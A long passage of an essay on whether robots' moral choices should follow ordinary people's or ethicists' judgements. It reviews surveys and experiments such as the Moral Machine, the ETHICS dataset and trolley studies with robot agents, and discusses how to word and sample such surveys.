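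The expert figures come from very few people. Chen and colleagues used the exact form of the test for small samples, in which a p-value of 0.03125 means that six experts distinguished between the scenarios and all six leaned the same way (2 × ½⁶ = 0.03125). By the same arithmetic, the 0.125 for social justice theory corresponds to four experts who all leaned the same way, so it may have missed the threshold only because the sample was so small.

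These results do not show whether ethicists judge better than other people, or even differently, because the experts reported what each framework implies, not their own verdicts. The scenarios also differ in age, risk and setting, so the survey cannot isolate the reason for the difference. *From HHI to HRI* (Borenstein, Cruz and colleagues, 2023) describes a later survey that added a board game with an adult and a swimming lesson with a young child. Cruz and colleagues used similar scenarios and found that both risk and age affected whether people accepted deception. They warn, however, that something as trivial as the word "game" could explain a difference between two scenarios.

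*A Robot Ethics Dilemma* (2022), from the same project, sets out the arguments on both sides. Relying on folk morality risks the fallacy of common practice, which is assuming that something is ethical because most people do it. Even if most drivers break the speed limit on motorways, that does not make it right. It is also unclear whether different groups share core values, and whether those values change over time.

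The difficulties with experts are at least as serious. Philosophers have argued since Socrates about whether anyone can be an expert in ethics. The project's researchers defined experts as philosophy professors who teach ethics, and they admit that this criterion is imperfect. These professors may know nothing about robots, and they disagree profoundly with one another about both theory and practice.

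*A Robot Ethics Dilemma* proposes looking for acts that both ordinary people and moral experts approve of, because agreement could make it more likely that an act is appropriate. Where there is no agreement, a robot could do something that at least some people find reasonable, preferably when little is at stake. Based on the survey results, the overlap between the two groups would support stricter limits on false encouragement when someone is learning to sort pills than when they are learning a board game, at least if they are doing badly.

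Agreement between ordinary people and experts is better evidence that a judgement is right if the two groups tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each group is right about 70% of yes-or-no cases and their errors are independent. Both will be right in 49% of cases and both wrong in 9%, so when they agree, they will be right about 84% of the time. They will disagree in the other 42% of cases, and the robot will need another rule for those. If the groups always make the same errors, their agreement is no more reliable than either group alone. The real benefit of agreement probably lies between these extremes, because ethicists share many of other people's biases.

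### Deriving "ought" from "is"

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, object in principle to taking a robot's morality from observations of people. They distinguish machines that imitate people, including those that copy survey answers, from machines whose behaviour is anchored in values such as honesty and fairness. "Many people find deception to be unethical" describes the world, while "Lying is unethical" is a normative statement, one that guides action. Going straight from the first statement to the second is the mistake philosophers call deriving an "ought" from an "is".

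The 2018 paper expresses the rule in logic. For any conclusion *c* and full set of premises *p*:

∀c ∀p (Nc ∧ Gc → Np)

Here N*c* means the conclusion is normative, G*c* means it rests entirely on the premises, and N*p* means at least one premise is normative.

Kim and colleagues accept that adding a normative premise, such as "machines ought to have our values", makes the argument valid, but they consider the premise flawed. Most people cheat a little, and a machine that copied them would do harm. People do not want to hold some of the values they observe in others, so they have no reason to want those values in machines.

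This reply is a stronger objection to copying people's conduct than to copying their judgements. People who cheat on their expenses usually say that cheating is wrong, and a robot that followed lay judgement would follow what they say. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, discuss "bounded ethicality", in which unconscious influences lead people to act against their own moral beliefs. A robot guided by those beliefs could avoid some of this behaviour.

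Judgements have biases too. The 2018 paper mentions outcome bias, in which people think worse of an act because they dislike how it turned out. Surveying philosophers would not help either. The 2021 paper cites several studies in which professional ethicists' judgements were as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as lay people's. Kim and colleagues conclude that designers need independently defensible principles even to decide which data a machine should learn from.

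Their alternative is a hybrid, in which ethical theory supplies the principles and observation supplies only facts. They state three principles in formal logic, and a plan of action has to satisfy all of them. One is a generalisation principle based on Kant. If *C* stands for an agent's reasons and *A* for the act, agent *a*'s plan passes only if:

◇ₐP[∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a)]

The symbol ⇒ₓ means that agent *x* takes the reasons to justify the act, P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "*a* can rationally believe that". In one example, a man steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. If everybody with those reasons stole, the shop would install security and he could not get away with it. He cannot rationally believe otherwise, so the theft is wrong. Of the other two principles, one requires an act to produce at least as much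 utility as any alternative, and the other requires a plan to be consistent with other people's plans.

Public opinion still matters in this system. The 2018 paper suggests that a poll could help estimate whether a thief would get away with it if everyone stole. Similarly, if drivers somewhere think it unacceptable to cut into a lane of traffic, a car that does so will reduce utility there. Their disapproval counts as a fact about the consequences of cutting in, but does not by itself make the act wrong.

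McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, replied to these papers by arguing that the three principles give wrong answers, though he does not defend copying lay judgements. If two guests at a party both want the last slice of brie, the one who gets there first spoils the other's plan but does nothing wrong. In a more serious case, everyone who buys a driverless car agrees that, when a crash is unavoidable, the car may veer into pedestrians if there are fewer of them than people on board. McDonald argues that this policy satisfies all three principles but is wrong because it uses bystanders merely as a means of saving passengers. He would put more weight on Kant's rule against treating people as mere means, though he doubts that a machine could apply it.

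McDonald's reply also supports the case for lay judgement, although he does not say so. His examples work because readers judge that taking the cheese is fine and that veering into the pedestrians is not. Rawls tested principles against considered judgements in the same way. Kim and colleagues hoped to avoid relying on moral intuitions, but it is hard to see how anyone could choose between their principles and McDonald's without relying on some.

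The "ought" from "is" objection does not refute either the evidence claim or the legitimacy claim, because each can include a normative premise. Defenders of the evidence claim can say that acts that careful judges condemn are probably wrong. The findings about bias are a more serious objection, because they give reasons to doubt this premise. Defenders of the legitimacy claim can say that people are entitled to a say in how machines treat them. Bias weakens this claim much less, because it does not depend on the public always being right. Kim and colleagues allow that voting may be the best procedure for making political decisions, but call it "notoriously flawed as a moral tool".

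A majority vote does not always make a decision legitimate. Pennsylvania's constitutional convention of 1837–38 voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the right to vote. The result was unjust, and it was also a poor example of legitimate decision-making, because it took a basic right from people who had no fair share in the decision. If most survey respondents wanted a hospital robot to serve patients of one religion last, the hospital should refuse for the same reason. The argument from legitimacy therefore needs some protection for minorities, which a survey cannot provide.

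### Maximin and fair principles

Leben offers a standard that does not depend on opinion. His Maximin rule selects the act under which the worst-off person does best. It belongs to the contractarian tradition, which holds that the right rules are those that self-interested people would agree to from a fair starting point. Leben follows Rawls's later work and imagines people who do not know which position they will occupy. They would want the worst position to be as good as possible, in case it turned out to be theirs.

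For a driverless car, the rule compares people's chances of survival. In a hypothetical case, the car can either stay in its lane and endanger five pedestrians or swerve and endanger one cyclist.

| Option | Cyclist's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance | Lowest chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 100% | 20% | 20% | 4.0 |
| Swerve | 10% | 100% | 10% | 0.9 |

Under maximin, the car stays in its lane, because a 20% chance is better than 10%. Most people would probably want it to swerve if they judge this case as they judge the runaway train, where the majority would let one person die to save five. This is an extrapolation, because the train dilemma involves certain deaths rather than probabilities.

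Leben could answer that popular verdicts are biased. But an old objection to maximin begins from his own starting point. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six people would survive 85% of the time if the car swerved and only 33% of the time if it stayed. A self-interested person would surely prefer the car to swerve. Maximin follows only if people must ignore these odds, or care about nothing except the worst result, and contractarians disagree about that. A manufacturer that adopted the rule would have to defend it to the families of the pedestrians, who have no particular reason to accept it.

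The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, not to discover the true moral theory. Even someone who found the true theory could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and argument, so building it into powerful machines would impose it on people who reject it. He also argues that AI cannot become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, because people can be mistaken.

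He considers three ways of finding such principles. The first is to find principles that people already share for different reasons, and human rights are his main candidate. The second is to ask what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society. He thinks they would probably want AI to be safe, and perhaps to remain open to human control. They might also want it to bring the greatest benefit to the worst off. That resembles Leben's rule, but it governs how society shares a technology's benefits, not how a car should steer. The third is to combine individual views through voting or some other method.

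Fair principles would help with the hospital that might discriminate by religion, because such discrimination violates human rights however many people favour it. They help less with the morphine request, because giving the drug, refusing it and trying another doctor could each be defended as respecting the patient's dignity. Gabriel acknowledges that people can agree on a word such as "fairness" while disagreeing about what it requires. One sensible arrangement is to use fair principles to exclude some options and lay judgement to choose among the rest.

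### Correcting lay judgements

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg start from ordinary people's judgements but try to remove the errors. They describe a transplant surgeon who was woken at three in the morning and had a few minutes to decide which patient would get a kidney. He was groggy, could not review the charts and presumably liked some patients more than others. Ordinary people can also be ignorant, confused or biased. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose using AI to predict what people would say if they didn't have these failings.

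The idea has a precedent in American law. In the 1970s Justice Thurgood Marshall argued that most Americans knew too little about the death penalty to judge it and would reject it if they knew more. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite a 1976 study as confirming his hypothesis. They suggest a different technique for each kind of error.

- **Ignorance:** researchers give groups of respondents different amounts of relevant information and measure how far the answers change.
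- **Confusion:** they describe each patient by three, six or nine features. If a feature matters to someone only when there are nine to keep track of, the person may have been confused.
- **Bias:** they hide features such as race, and then check whether black and white patients who are otherwise alike have the same chance of getting the kidney. This check is necessary because a postcode, for example, can reveal someone's race indirectly.

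A model trained on the results would predict the verdicts of informed, rational and impartial people. The proposal draws on ideal observer theory, which links wrongness to what such a person would disapprove of. But Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat these verdicts only as evidence of what is right. They also want the model to advise doctors, and would not hand the decision over to it completely in the foreseeable future. A robot that acted on corrected judgements by itself would therefore go beyond their proposal.

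They argue that the corrections do not impose an outside standard, since people already criticise one another for being ignorant or biased. This is convincing when respondents accept the correction. Suppose people approve of the robot nurse giving an unapproved dose because they think morphine is harmless. If they change their minds when researchers explain that an overdose can stop a patient breathing, the new verdict is still theirs, and it is closer to Rawls's idea of a considered judgement. Hiding a patient's race is equally acceptable if respondents agree that race should not count, as the vast majority did in the team's preliminary surveys about kidneys.

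Other corrections are harder to defend. Most participants in those surveys also said that a patient's past smoking or abuse of alcohol or drugs should affect who gets a kidney. Some people think this unfair, and most kidney exchanges do not consider such behaviour. A designer who removed the majority view as a prejudice against addicts might be replacing a lay judgement with their own, because the respondents might know all the medical facts and still believe that people bear some responsibility for their illnesses. Even the technique for finding confusion depends on interpretation. A feature may matter more in one context than in another for good reasons, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that this can be hard to tell apart from confusion.

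Correcting people's judgements can therefore strengthen the evidence claim while weakening the legitimacy claim. A prediction of what people would say if they were better informed may be more accurate than what they have actually said, but nobody has yet agreed to it. Designers can reduce this problem by showing people the corrected verdict, with the facts and reasons behind it, and asking whether they accept it. If most informed respondents still reject the correction, the designers may have good grounds for using it anyway, but they can no longer say that the robot follows ordinary people's judgement.

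## Fixing whose act people are asked to judge

A researcher studying people's views on the morphine request can ask at least three questions. Should a human nurse give the dose? Should the robot nurse give it? Should engineers program the robot to give it in such cases? The questions involve the same patient and drug but differ in the judged agent, meaning the person or machine whose act respondents evaluate. Someone might trust an experienced nurse to make an exception to the rule, deny the robot that freedom, and object most of all to a company deciding in advance for every patient.

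Earlier experiments compared how people judge humans with how they judge machines. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, added judgements of the programmers. They argue that designers have to choose whether a machine should follow the norms people apply to humans, to machines, or to those who design machines. All three sets of judgements come from the public. Asking ordinary people what engineers should program is different from asking engineers, whose own moral preferences may not match the public's.

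### Humans and robots at the switch

Malle and his colleagues published the first comparison in 2015, based on two online experiments with 316 participants in total. Four miners are on a train that has lost its brakes and steering and will crash into a wall. A repairman or, in other versions, "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" is checking the rail switches and can send the train onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner. Participants judged whether the sacrifice was permissible, whether the decision was morally wrong, and how much blame the agent deserved.

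According to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants found the sacrifice more permissible for the robot than for the human, and far fewer called it wrong when the robot made it. They blamed the human considerably more for acting than for not acting, but blamed the robot almost equally for either. This seemed to show that people expect robots to be more utilitarian. If so, a robot that followed the norms for human repairmen would let four people die in cases where the public wanted it to act.

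The difference did not hold consistently. In a 2016 follow-up, *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz ran three more experiments with 1,997 participants. They added drawings of the agent, which was a human, a mechanical-looking robot, a humanoid robot or a stationary AI system. Participants marked blame on a slider from "none at all" to "the most blame possible". These are the average ratings from the experiments that showed a difference.

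| Version | Human acts | Human holds back | Robot acts | Robot holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, mechanical robot pictured | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Experiment 3, text only | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Experiment 3, mechanical robot pictured | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |

Experiment 2, the largest of the three, did not replicate the pattern. Participants blamed every kind of agent more for acting than for not acting, by 18.1 points for the human and 13.4 for the mechanical robot. The evidence from experiment 3 is also weak. The p-value was 0.08 for the pictured version and 0.031 for the text version. The second value appears to come from a one-sided test, since the usual two-sided test on the same statistic gives about 0.06.

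The robot's appearance may matter too. Participants judged the humanoid robot much as they judged the human, but they judged the mechanical robot differently. When Malle and Scheutz compared the two robots directly in experiment 1, however, the difference was not significant (p = 0.11), so the effect of a human-like body remains a plausible guess.

Wording had a clearer effect. In half of the first experiment, the story described directing the train "toward the single miner" instead of switching it "onto the side rail". With that wording, the contrast between human and robot disappeared.

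None of the three experiments found a reliable difference in judgements of wrongness. In the third, 18% of participants thought it wrong for the mechanical robot to act and 24% thought it wrong to hold back. For the human, the figures were 25% and 20%, and chance could easily produce these differences. Many participants refused to treat machines as moral agents. Between 23% and 36% rejected the idea of blaming one, and between 12% and 17% rejected calling its decision wrong.

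Chen and Xie report that Malle and his colleagues returned to the dilemma in 2025 with thirteen studies, which found that people hold humans and robots to similar norms in such dilemmas. But people still blame a human less than a robot for doing nothing. They seem to make allowances for a person who cannot bring himself to kill, but not for a machine. This is good news for designers, because judgements of blame are the least useful ones for a robot deciding how to act.

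Some other work supports this. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that blame depended on whether an agent had violated a norm, and that this effect was the same for humans and machines. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz) compared American and Japanese participants, and its subtitle describes the blame judgements in the two countries as "parallel".

### Mentioning the programmers

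Chen and Xie used the same mine-train scenario in August 2025 with 1,002 American adults, recruited online to approximate the population by sex, age and ethnicity. Each participant read one of four versions and answered yes or no to whether redirecting the train was permissible and whether the agent should do it. The agent at the switch was a repairman in one version and the state-of-the-art robot in another. A third version added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. In the fourth, the robot was still at the switch, but participants judged whether it was permissible for the engineers to program it to redirect the train and whether they should do so.

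| Judged agent | Permissible | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot, no mention of programmers | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot that engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot similarly, but approved less when the story mentioned the engineers, which Chen and Xie call a "programmer visibility effect". The four groups differed overall on both questions (p = 0.034 for "permissible" and 0.006 for "should"), but some of the individual comparisons were much stronger than others.

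| Comparison | Permissible, difference in points | Should, difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Robot against repairman | −0.1 (p = 0.988) | +5.6 (p = 0.143) |
| Programmed robot against robot | −9.2 (p = 0.029) | −10.4 (p = 0.008) |
| Engineers against robot | −8.1 (p = 0.053) | −13.4 (p = 0.001) |
| Programmed robot against repairman | −9.3 (p = 0.027) | −4.8 (p = 0.233) |
| Engineers against repairman | −8.2 (p = 0.050) | −7.8 (p = 0.058) |

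The best-supported finding is that fewer people thought engineers should program the sacrifice than thought an unexplained robot should carry it out. With ten comparisons, a strict correction for chance findings would require a p-value below 0.005, and only this comparison meets that threshold. The evidence that people hold engineers to a stricter standard than a human at the switch is weak on both questions. So the experiment is some evidence that mentioning programmers lowers approval, but it doesn't establish that the public has three separate sets of norms.

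The figures for the programmed robot and for the engineers are also within about one point of each other on "permissible" and three on "should". Approval seems to have fallen because the story mentioned programming, and it made little difference whether people judged the machine or its makers. Every real robot has programmers, so a question that doesn't mention them omits an apparently relevant fact. Rawls wanted competent judges to know the facts of a case, and by that standard the answers about the programmed robot are better ones to follow.

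Chen and Xie offer two explanations for the drop. Programming turns a tragic exception into a rule for all future cases, and people may object to the rule more than to the single act. Or they may object to giving a machine such a task at all. Participants' free-text answers give some support to both, although a language model sorted them and the analysis was exploratory. Objections that a robot should not make life-and-death decisions appeared in 7.6% of answers about the plain robot and 12.4% about the programmed one. That rise of about five points could account for perhaps half of the fall in "permissible" answers. But only 5.6% of those judging the engineers raised the objection, and their approval was just as low, so something else must have influenced them.

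The finding that humans and robots get the same verdict may depend on how the question was worded. Chen and Xie describe their permissibility question as being about directing the train "toward the single miner", the phrase that had removed the contrast in blame nine years earlier. If they had asked about switching the train onto a side rail, people might have judged the robot and the repairman differently. Nobody seems to have tested whether this change in wording affects judgements of what an agent should do.

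Of the 715 people who thought the train should go onto the side rail, 89 also said that sending it there was impermissible. They may have felt that killing the miner is still forbidden even when it is the best option left. A robot that discards every option people call impermissible before choosing the best of the rest would rule out the act these respondents wanted it to take.

### Where robots get different norms

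The mine train dilemma may not reveal differences in how people judge humans and machines. Kneer and Viehoff (2025), whose work Chen and Xie summarise, suggest that the type of agent is unlikely to matter when most people already favour saving the greater number. They studied the allocation of scarce resources, where fairness can conflict with doing the most good overall. In an invented example, a ward has one ventilator and two patients. Giving it to the patient who is more likely to survive does more good, but drawing lots treats them equally. Kneer and Viehoff found that people were more likely to think an AI should choose fairness over total welfare than to think a human should.

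That is nearly the reverse of the 2015 result. Experiments on rescues also conflict with the idea that people want robots to maximise lives saved. *Innocence over utilitarianism* covers eight experiments with 3,752 participants, in which a rescuer could save either one innocent victim of an accident or the two people who had caused it. Participants judged a robot more favourably for saving the innocent person, and a web survey of about 19,000 people found the same pattern. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes this research as showing that people accepted either choice from a human lifeguard but condemned a robot that saved the two culprits. In the rescue case, unlike the mine train case, doing nothing is not an option, so respondents cannot prefer that the robot not intervene.

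According to *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, people accept a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but not a machine's, even if the circumstances and results are identical. Yet they allow both human and robot nurses to disobey an order that might violate the patient's autonomy. If a hospital surveyed people about human nurses and programmed a robot with the answers, the robot would match people's judgements of robots on disobedience but not on forced medication. A general adjustment, such as making the robot a little more cautious, would not correct this, because people judge humans and machines differently for some decisions but not others.

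People judge humans and machines just as unevenly after accidents. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) reviews many experiments in which people blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver for a comparable crash. But when a driver and a partly automated car both failed to avoid a pedestrian, people typically blamed the driver most. People were also less outraged by discrimination from a machine than from a human, perhaps because they did not think the machine intended it. Designers who took this milder reaction as permission would build robots that treat some patients worse than others but provoke less anger than a nurse who did the same. This is another reason to ask people what a robot should do rather than how much they would blame it.

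### What respondents assume about a clever robot

A respondent has to imagine the robot, and may assume it has qualities the story never mentions. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, tested one such assumption in nine studies with nearly 4,000 participants. In the main studies, British participants read about a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI and, instead of judging particular acts, rated what they expected him or it to be like on seven-point scales.

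In one study, a breakthrough suddenly raised the agent's intelligence, which the researchers defined narrowly as the ability to achieve whatever goals it has. Participants then expected the agent to understand moral norms much better, which is reasonable enough, since understanding norms takes some intelligence. But they also expected it to care more about helping others, avoiding harm and being fair. Their ratings of its moral motivation rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI. Trust in OmegaAI also rose, while trust in Tom did not change significantly.

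Myers and Everett think this inference is risky, because skill at reaching goals is no evidence that the goals are good. They accept that more capable AI systems have recently tended to match human moral intuitions better, but attribute this largely to developers' deliberate safety work. A system built without that work could be just as capable but much less considerate.

Phrases such as "advanced state-of-the-art" could skew a survey about robots. If respondents take the phrase to mean that the robot is well-intentioned, they may allow it more freedom than they would allow the machine the hospital has actually bought. It is a guess that the traits people expect of a robot affect how they judge its acts, but the risk is easy to guard against. The description can state what the robot detects, how often it makes mistakes and who can override it, and leave out the praise.

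### Should the robot decide at all?

Bigman and Gray (2018) found that people are averse to machines making moral decisions where human lives are at stake. This is a problem for the whole proposal, because "a robot should not decide this" is itself a lay judgement. A robot that follows lay judgements therefore seems bound to follow this one and leave the choice to somebody else.

This aversion varies, however, with the decision and between groups of people. The nurse experiments suggest that people object to particular decisions by machines, such as forced medication, more than to machine decisions in general. Bonnefon and colleagues describe growing evidence that people who fear bias from human decision-makers may be the least averse to a machine, apparently because they think the present system treats them badly enough to justify the risk. An average over the whole population would hide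 their view.

Some resistance also rests on mistaken comparisons. In a representative German sample that Bonnefon and colleagues cite, people thought human experts wrongly predicted loan defaults or reoffending 20 to 30% of the time, and demanded an error rate below 10% from a machine. The experts' real error rate is probably higher than people thought. Similarly, patients worry that they will not understand an AI's medical recommendation, but they overestimate how well they understand their doctor's. If people drop such an objection after getting accurate information, their later answer is the better one to follow. The ratings of OmegaAI suggest that making the machine sound cleverer might also win people over, but that would exploit a mistake instead of correcting one.

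Even a well-informed objection does not always mean that the robot should do nothing. In the mine, a robot that declines to decide leaves the train on course, and four people die. More than three-quarters of participants thought the plain robot should redirect the train, and so did 68.3% of the group that heard about its programmers. Some of them may well dislike having a robot at the switch, but they want it to act once it is there and nobody else can reach the lever in time. By contrast, if the robot nurse can find another doctor within a few minutes, it can respect people's aversion with little harm to the patient.

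Researchers should therefore ask separately who ought to decide and what ought to happen. If the only answers are "permissible" and "impermissible", a respondent who believes that no robot should choose who dies will probably tick "impermissible". The researcher then records a vote against the sacrifice, although the respondent might have approved of it if a human had made the decision. For the morphine case, the questions could be worded as follows.

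- *Engineers have programmed a robot nurse to respond to requests for medicine. A patient in severe pain asks for more morphine, and the robot cannot reach the doctor who approves doses.*
- *Should the robot make this decision, or should it leave the decision to a person, even if that takes longer?*
- *Suppose that nobody else can decide for the next hour. Should the robot give the dose, refuse it, or stay with the patient and keep calling?*

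The answers about who should decide can help determine when the robot should defer, and the other answers specify what it should do when deferral fails.

### Choosing a question and keeping to it

For a robot that will act by itself, the best default is to ask people what the robot should do and to mention that engineers programmed it. This describes the real situation and reveals differences like the one over forced medication. It also fits the legitimacy claim better, because people surveyed about human nurses have not said how machines should treat them.

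Asking people to judge the engineers' act suits decisions that a manufacturer or regulator makes once for a whole fleet, such as how driverless cars should respond when some harm is unavoidable. These decisions set a standing rule, and respondents should know that they are judging one. For a single unusual request on a hospital ward, asking about the engineers may prompt objections to rules in general that have little to do with the patient.

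If a system only advises a person, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's kidney model would, designers should ask about the human's act. Questions about humans are also a useful comparison, because people have far more practice judging one another than judging robots. Designers who already have a large set of judgements about humans can give new respondents a sample of the same cases with a robot in place of the human. If the verdicts match, the old data may be good enough for similar cases, but if they differ, the designers need new answers.

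Whichever question designers choose, they should settle its wording before they gather data. Suppose a company decides that its robot may sacrifice one person for four only if at least 70% of respondents say it should (an invented threshold). On Chen and Xie's figures, the robot would act if the company had asked about the repairman or the plain robot, but not if the company had asked about the programmed robot or the engineers. A company that had run all four versions could pick the result it preferred and still claim to follow public opinion. With a simple majority as the threshold, all four versions would give the same result, so the risk is greatest when support is close to the threshold.

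To fix the wording, the designers have to name the judged agent and settle the verb ("permissible" or "should"), the description of the act, any picture of the robot, what respondents are told in the story about the robot's abilities and makers, and how to treat respondents who reject the question. They can first try several versions on a small pilot group to see which ones people misunderstand, as long as they do not choose a version for the verdicts it produces. Chen and Xie registered their main analyses publicly before collecting data, and a robot's designers could do the same with the full questionnaire.

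Keeping the wording fixed also helps prevent errors in later stages of the work. If half the cases ask about a nurse and half about a robot, a model trained on the answers may treat the switch from nurse to robot as a moral difference between the cases. If the designers find a fault in the wording halfway through, they will have to ask people the corrected question about the earlier cases too, or at least about enough of them to measure how much the answers change.

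## Collecting the judgements

A company's own employees are the easiest people to ask for moral judgements, but they are a poor substitute for the public. Bonnefon's *Editorial to the Special Issue on Morality and AI* summarises a study by Purcell and colleagues (2025), who found that people who build AI tend to favour different moral values for machines than the general population does. They traced the difference to the AI workforce's lack of demographic diversity, and thought that a more diverse workforce would help to reduce it.

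An invented example shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose that 70% of women and 50% of men think a care robot should tell a daughter that her father has skipped his lunch. In a population with equal numbers of each, 60% think so. In a firm with four men to every woman, where both think as men and women do elsewhere, the figure is 54%. Hiring more women would close this gap, but people who choose to build robots may also trust them more than their neighbours do, and hiring more women would not correct for that. The firm therefore still has to ask people outside.

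### Whom to ask

Researchers in this field mostly survey whoever is easy to reach, usually through a website that pays people to fill in questionnaires. Such a convenience sample is misleading when whatever makes people easy to reach also affects their views. For instance, people who earn money by answering questions online are probably more at ease with technology than the average hospital patient. Surveying more of them reduces the error due to chance but not this bias.

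A quota sample is a partial remedy. The researcher recruits set numbers from each group so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and sex, but the people who fill each quota are still volunteers. Suppose that half of a hospital's patients over 75 use the internet, and that 60% of those who do would let the robot nurse give the morphine, compared with 20% of those who don't (invented figures). The true figure for patients over 75 is 40%, but an online survey would give a figure of 60%, even if it included the right number of people over 75.

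A hospital could do better by drawing names at random from its list of patients, sending someone to the bedside of patients who cannot fill in a form, and recording how many refuse. It should also record whether each respondent is a patient, a relative or a member of staff. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, cite a study in which ethicists, health professionals and the general public preferred significantly different policies for allocating organs. In another study they cite, kidney specialists prioritised patients' health and wanted policymakers to deal with the social factors. Averaging such groups would hide a disagreement the hospital needs to know about.

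### The Moral Machine

The best-known collection of moral choices about machines comes from the Moral Machine, a website that Iyad Rahwan's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016. Visitors saw sets of 13 dilemmas in which a self-driving car could stay on course or swerve, and different characters would die in each case. One dilemma in each set was completely random. The other twelve, drawn from about 26 million possibilities, included two on each of six features: the characters' sex, age, fitness, social status, species and number.

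The dilemmas also varied in whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. Each person could judge only a tiny fraction of the possible cases, but because the combinations varied so much, the researchers could pool everyone's answers and estimate how each of the nine features affected people's choices.

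Around 4 million people in 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions. Overall, they preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and younger people over older ones. They also tended to spare pedestrians over passengers, and people crossing legally over jaywalkers.

The strength of these preferences varied between countries. The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters:

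- In North America and many European countries, participants had a stronger preference for leaving the car on course.
- In East Asian and Islamic countries, they had a weaker preference for sparing the young and a stronger one for sparing people who obeyed the law.
- In Latin American and French-speaking countries, they had a stronger preference for sparing women, the young, the fit and people of high status, and a weaker one for sparing humans over animals.

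Participants from poorer countries were also more lenient towards jaywalkers, perhaps because they were used to laxer enforcement of the law. In countries with greater economic inequality, participants more strongly favoured people of high status. A car that followed the worldwide average would therefore go against what people chose in some places where it drove. The worldwide average also describes only people who came across the Moral Machine website and chose to take part, so the sample, though large, is a convenience sample.

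A more basic objection is that the Moral Machine records preferences between outcomes rather than verdicts of right and wrong. Bonnefon, who helped to conceive the project, describes such research as identifying what people "actually want". Suppose that a small majority of visitors spare a doctor instead of a homeless man. All of them might think that either choice is permissible. Many might even think that a car should never take social status into account, but the website gave them no way to say so. Some visitors no doubt chose what they thought the car ought to do, but their answers show only which outcome they thought better, not whether they thought the other would be wrong.

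These data suit a designer who needs a ranking of outcomes, but they are less useful for a robot that must first find out which of its options are permissible. Researchers have since treated the answers as votes on how cars should behave and put the same dilemmas to language models.

### What the ETHICS dataset leaves out

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, asked for verdicts instead. The commonsense morality part of their ETHICS dataset has about 21,800 descriptions of something the narrator did. For the short descriptions, paid online workers wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. The longer ones came from Reddit. A language model has to predict whether the narrator clearly should not have done what is described.

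The researchers wanted every example to have a clear answer, so they had several workers label each one again and threw out those with low agreement. They also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. These choices made sense because the researchers were testing whether language models' answers match widely shared moral judgements, and nobody can mark a question that has no agreed answer.

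The exclusion creates two problems for a robot's designers. The first is that the morphine request comes close to one of the banned topics, because a large enough dose can kill, so the data offer little help with a case where the robot nurse most needs it. The second is that the data make the public look more united than it is. If workers label 1,000 scenarios and agree on 700 of them (invented figures), the other 300 are dropped, and the remaining data contain no sign that people disagreed about them. A system that learns from such data has no examples of disputed cases and may give a firm verdict on everything.

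The labels are also meant for normal circumstances. Hendrycks and colleagues count "I broke into a building" as wrong, although they note that a firefighter might do it to save someone. A robot that works among people will sometimes encounter such exceptions. The label "not clearly wrong" covers admirable, merely allowed and disputed acts, which a robot may need to treat differently from one another.

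Designers would do better to draw cases from decisions the robot will face, such as requests taken from a ward's records with the patients' details changed. They should keep the disputed cases and record how people divided on them. A few easy cases are still worth including because they help identify respondents who are not paying attention.

### Ratings, pairwise choices and "undecided"

With a rating scale, respondents judge one option at a time, for example from 1 for "completely permissible" to 7 for "completely wrong". Ratings can show that one wrong is worse than another, which matters when a robot has no acceptable option. However, people use scales differently, and one person's 5 may mean the same as another person's 3. Pairwise choices avoid this problem because respondents only have to pick the better of two options. But someone who would rather the robot refused the dose may think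 both options are wrong, or neither. Designers who use pairs should also ask whether each option is permissible.

Many pairwise surveys make people choose even when they cannot decide. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, point out that someone who is indifferent between two kidney patients might pick one today and the other tomorrow without changing strategy. They add that the patients are not indifferent to the outcome, so researchers need to model indifference instead of treating it as a preference.

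An "undecided" button would help, but people could press it for several reasons. A respondent may think that both options are fine, be torn between two bad ones, or want to know more about the patient. The robot can take either option in the first case, call a person in the second, and look for the missing fact in the third. So the survey should ask people why they are undecided, and also which way they lean, since some will press the button just to save effort. Researchers should also keep the undecided answers, unlike Chen and colleagues, who left out "uncertain" answers when they surveyed ethics experts about deception.

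### What interviews add

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 American adults online in 2024 to find out how people decide which patients should get kidneys. The participants imagined that they were community members of a hospital committee writing rules for these decisions. They discussed which facts about a patient should count, chose between two patients in each of three cases, and explained their choices.

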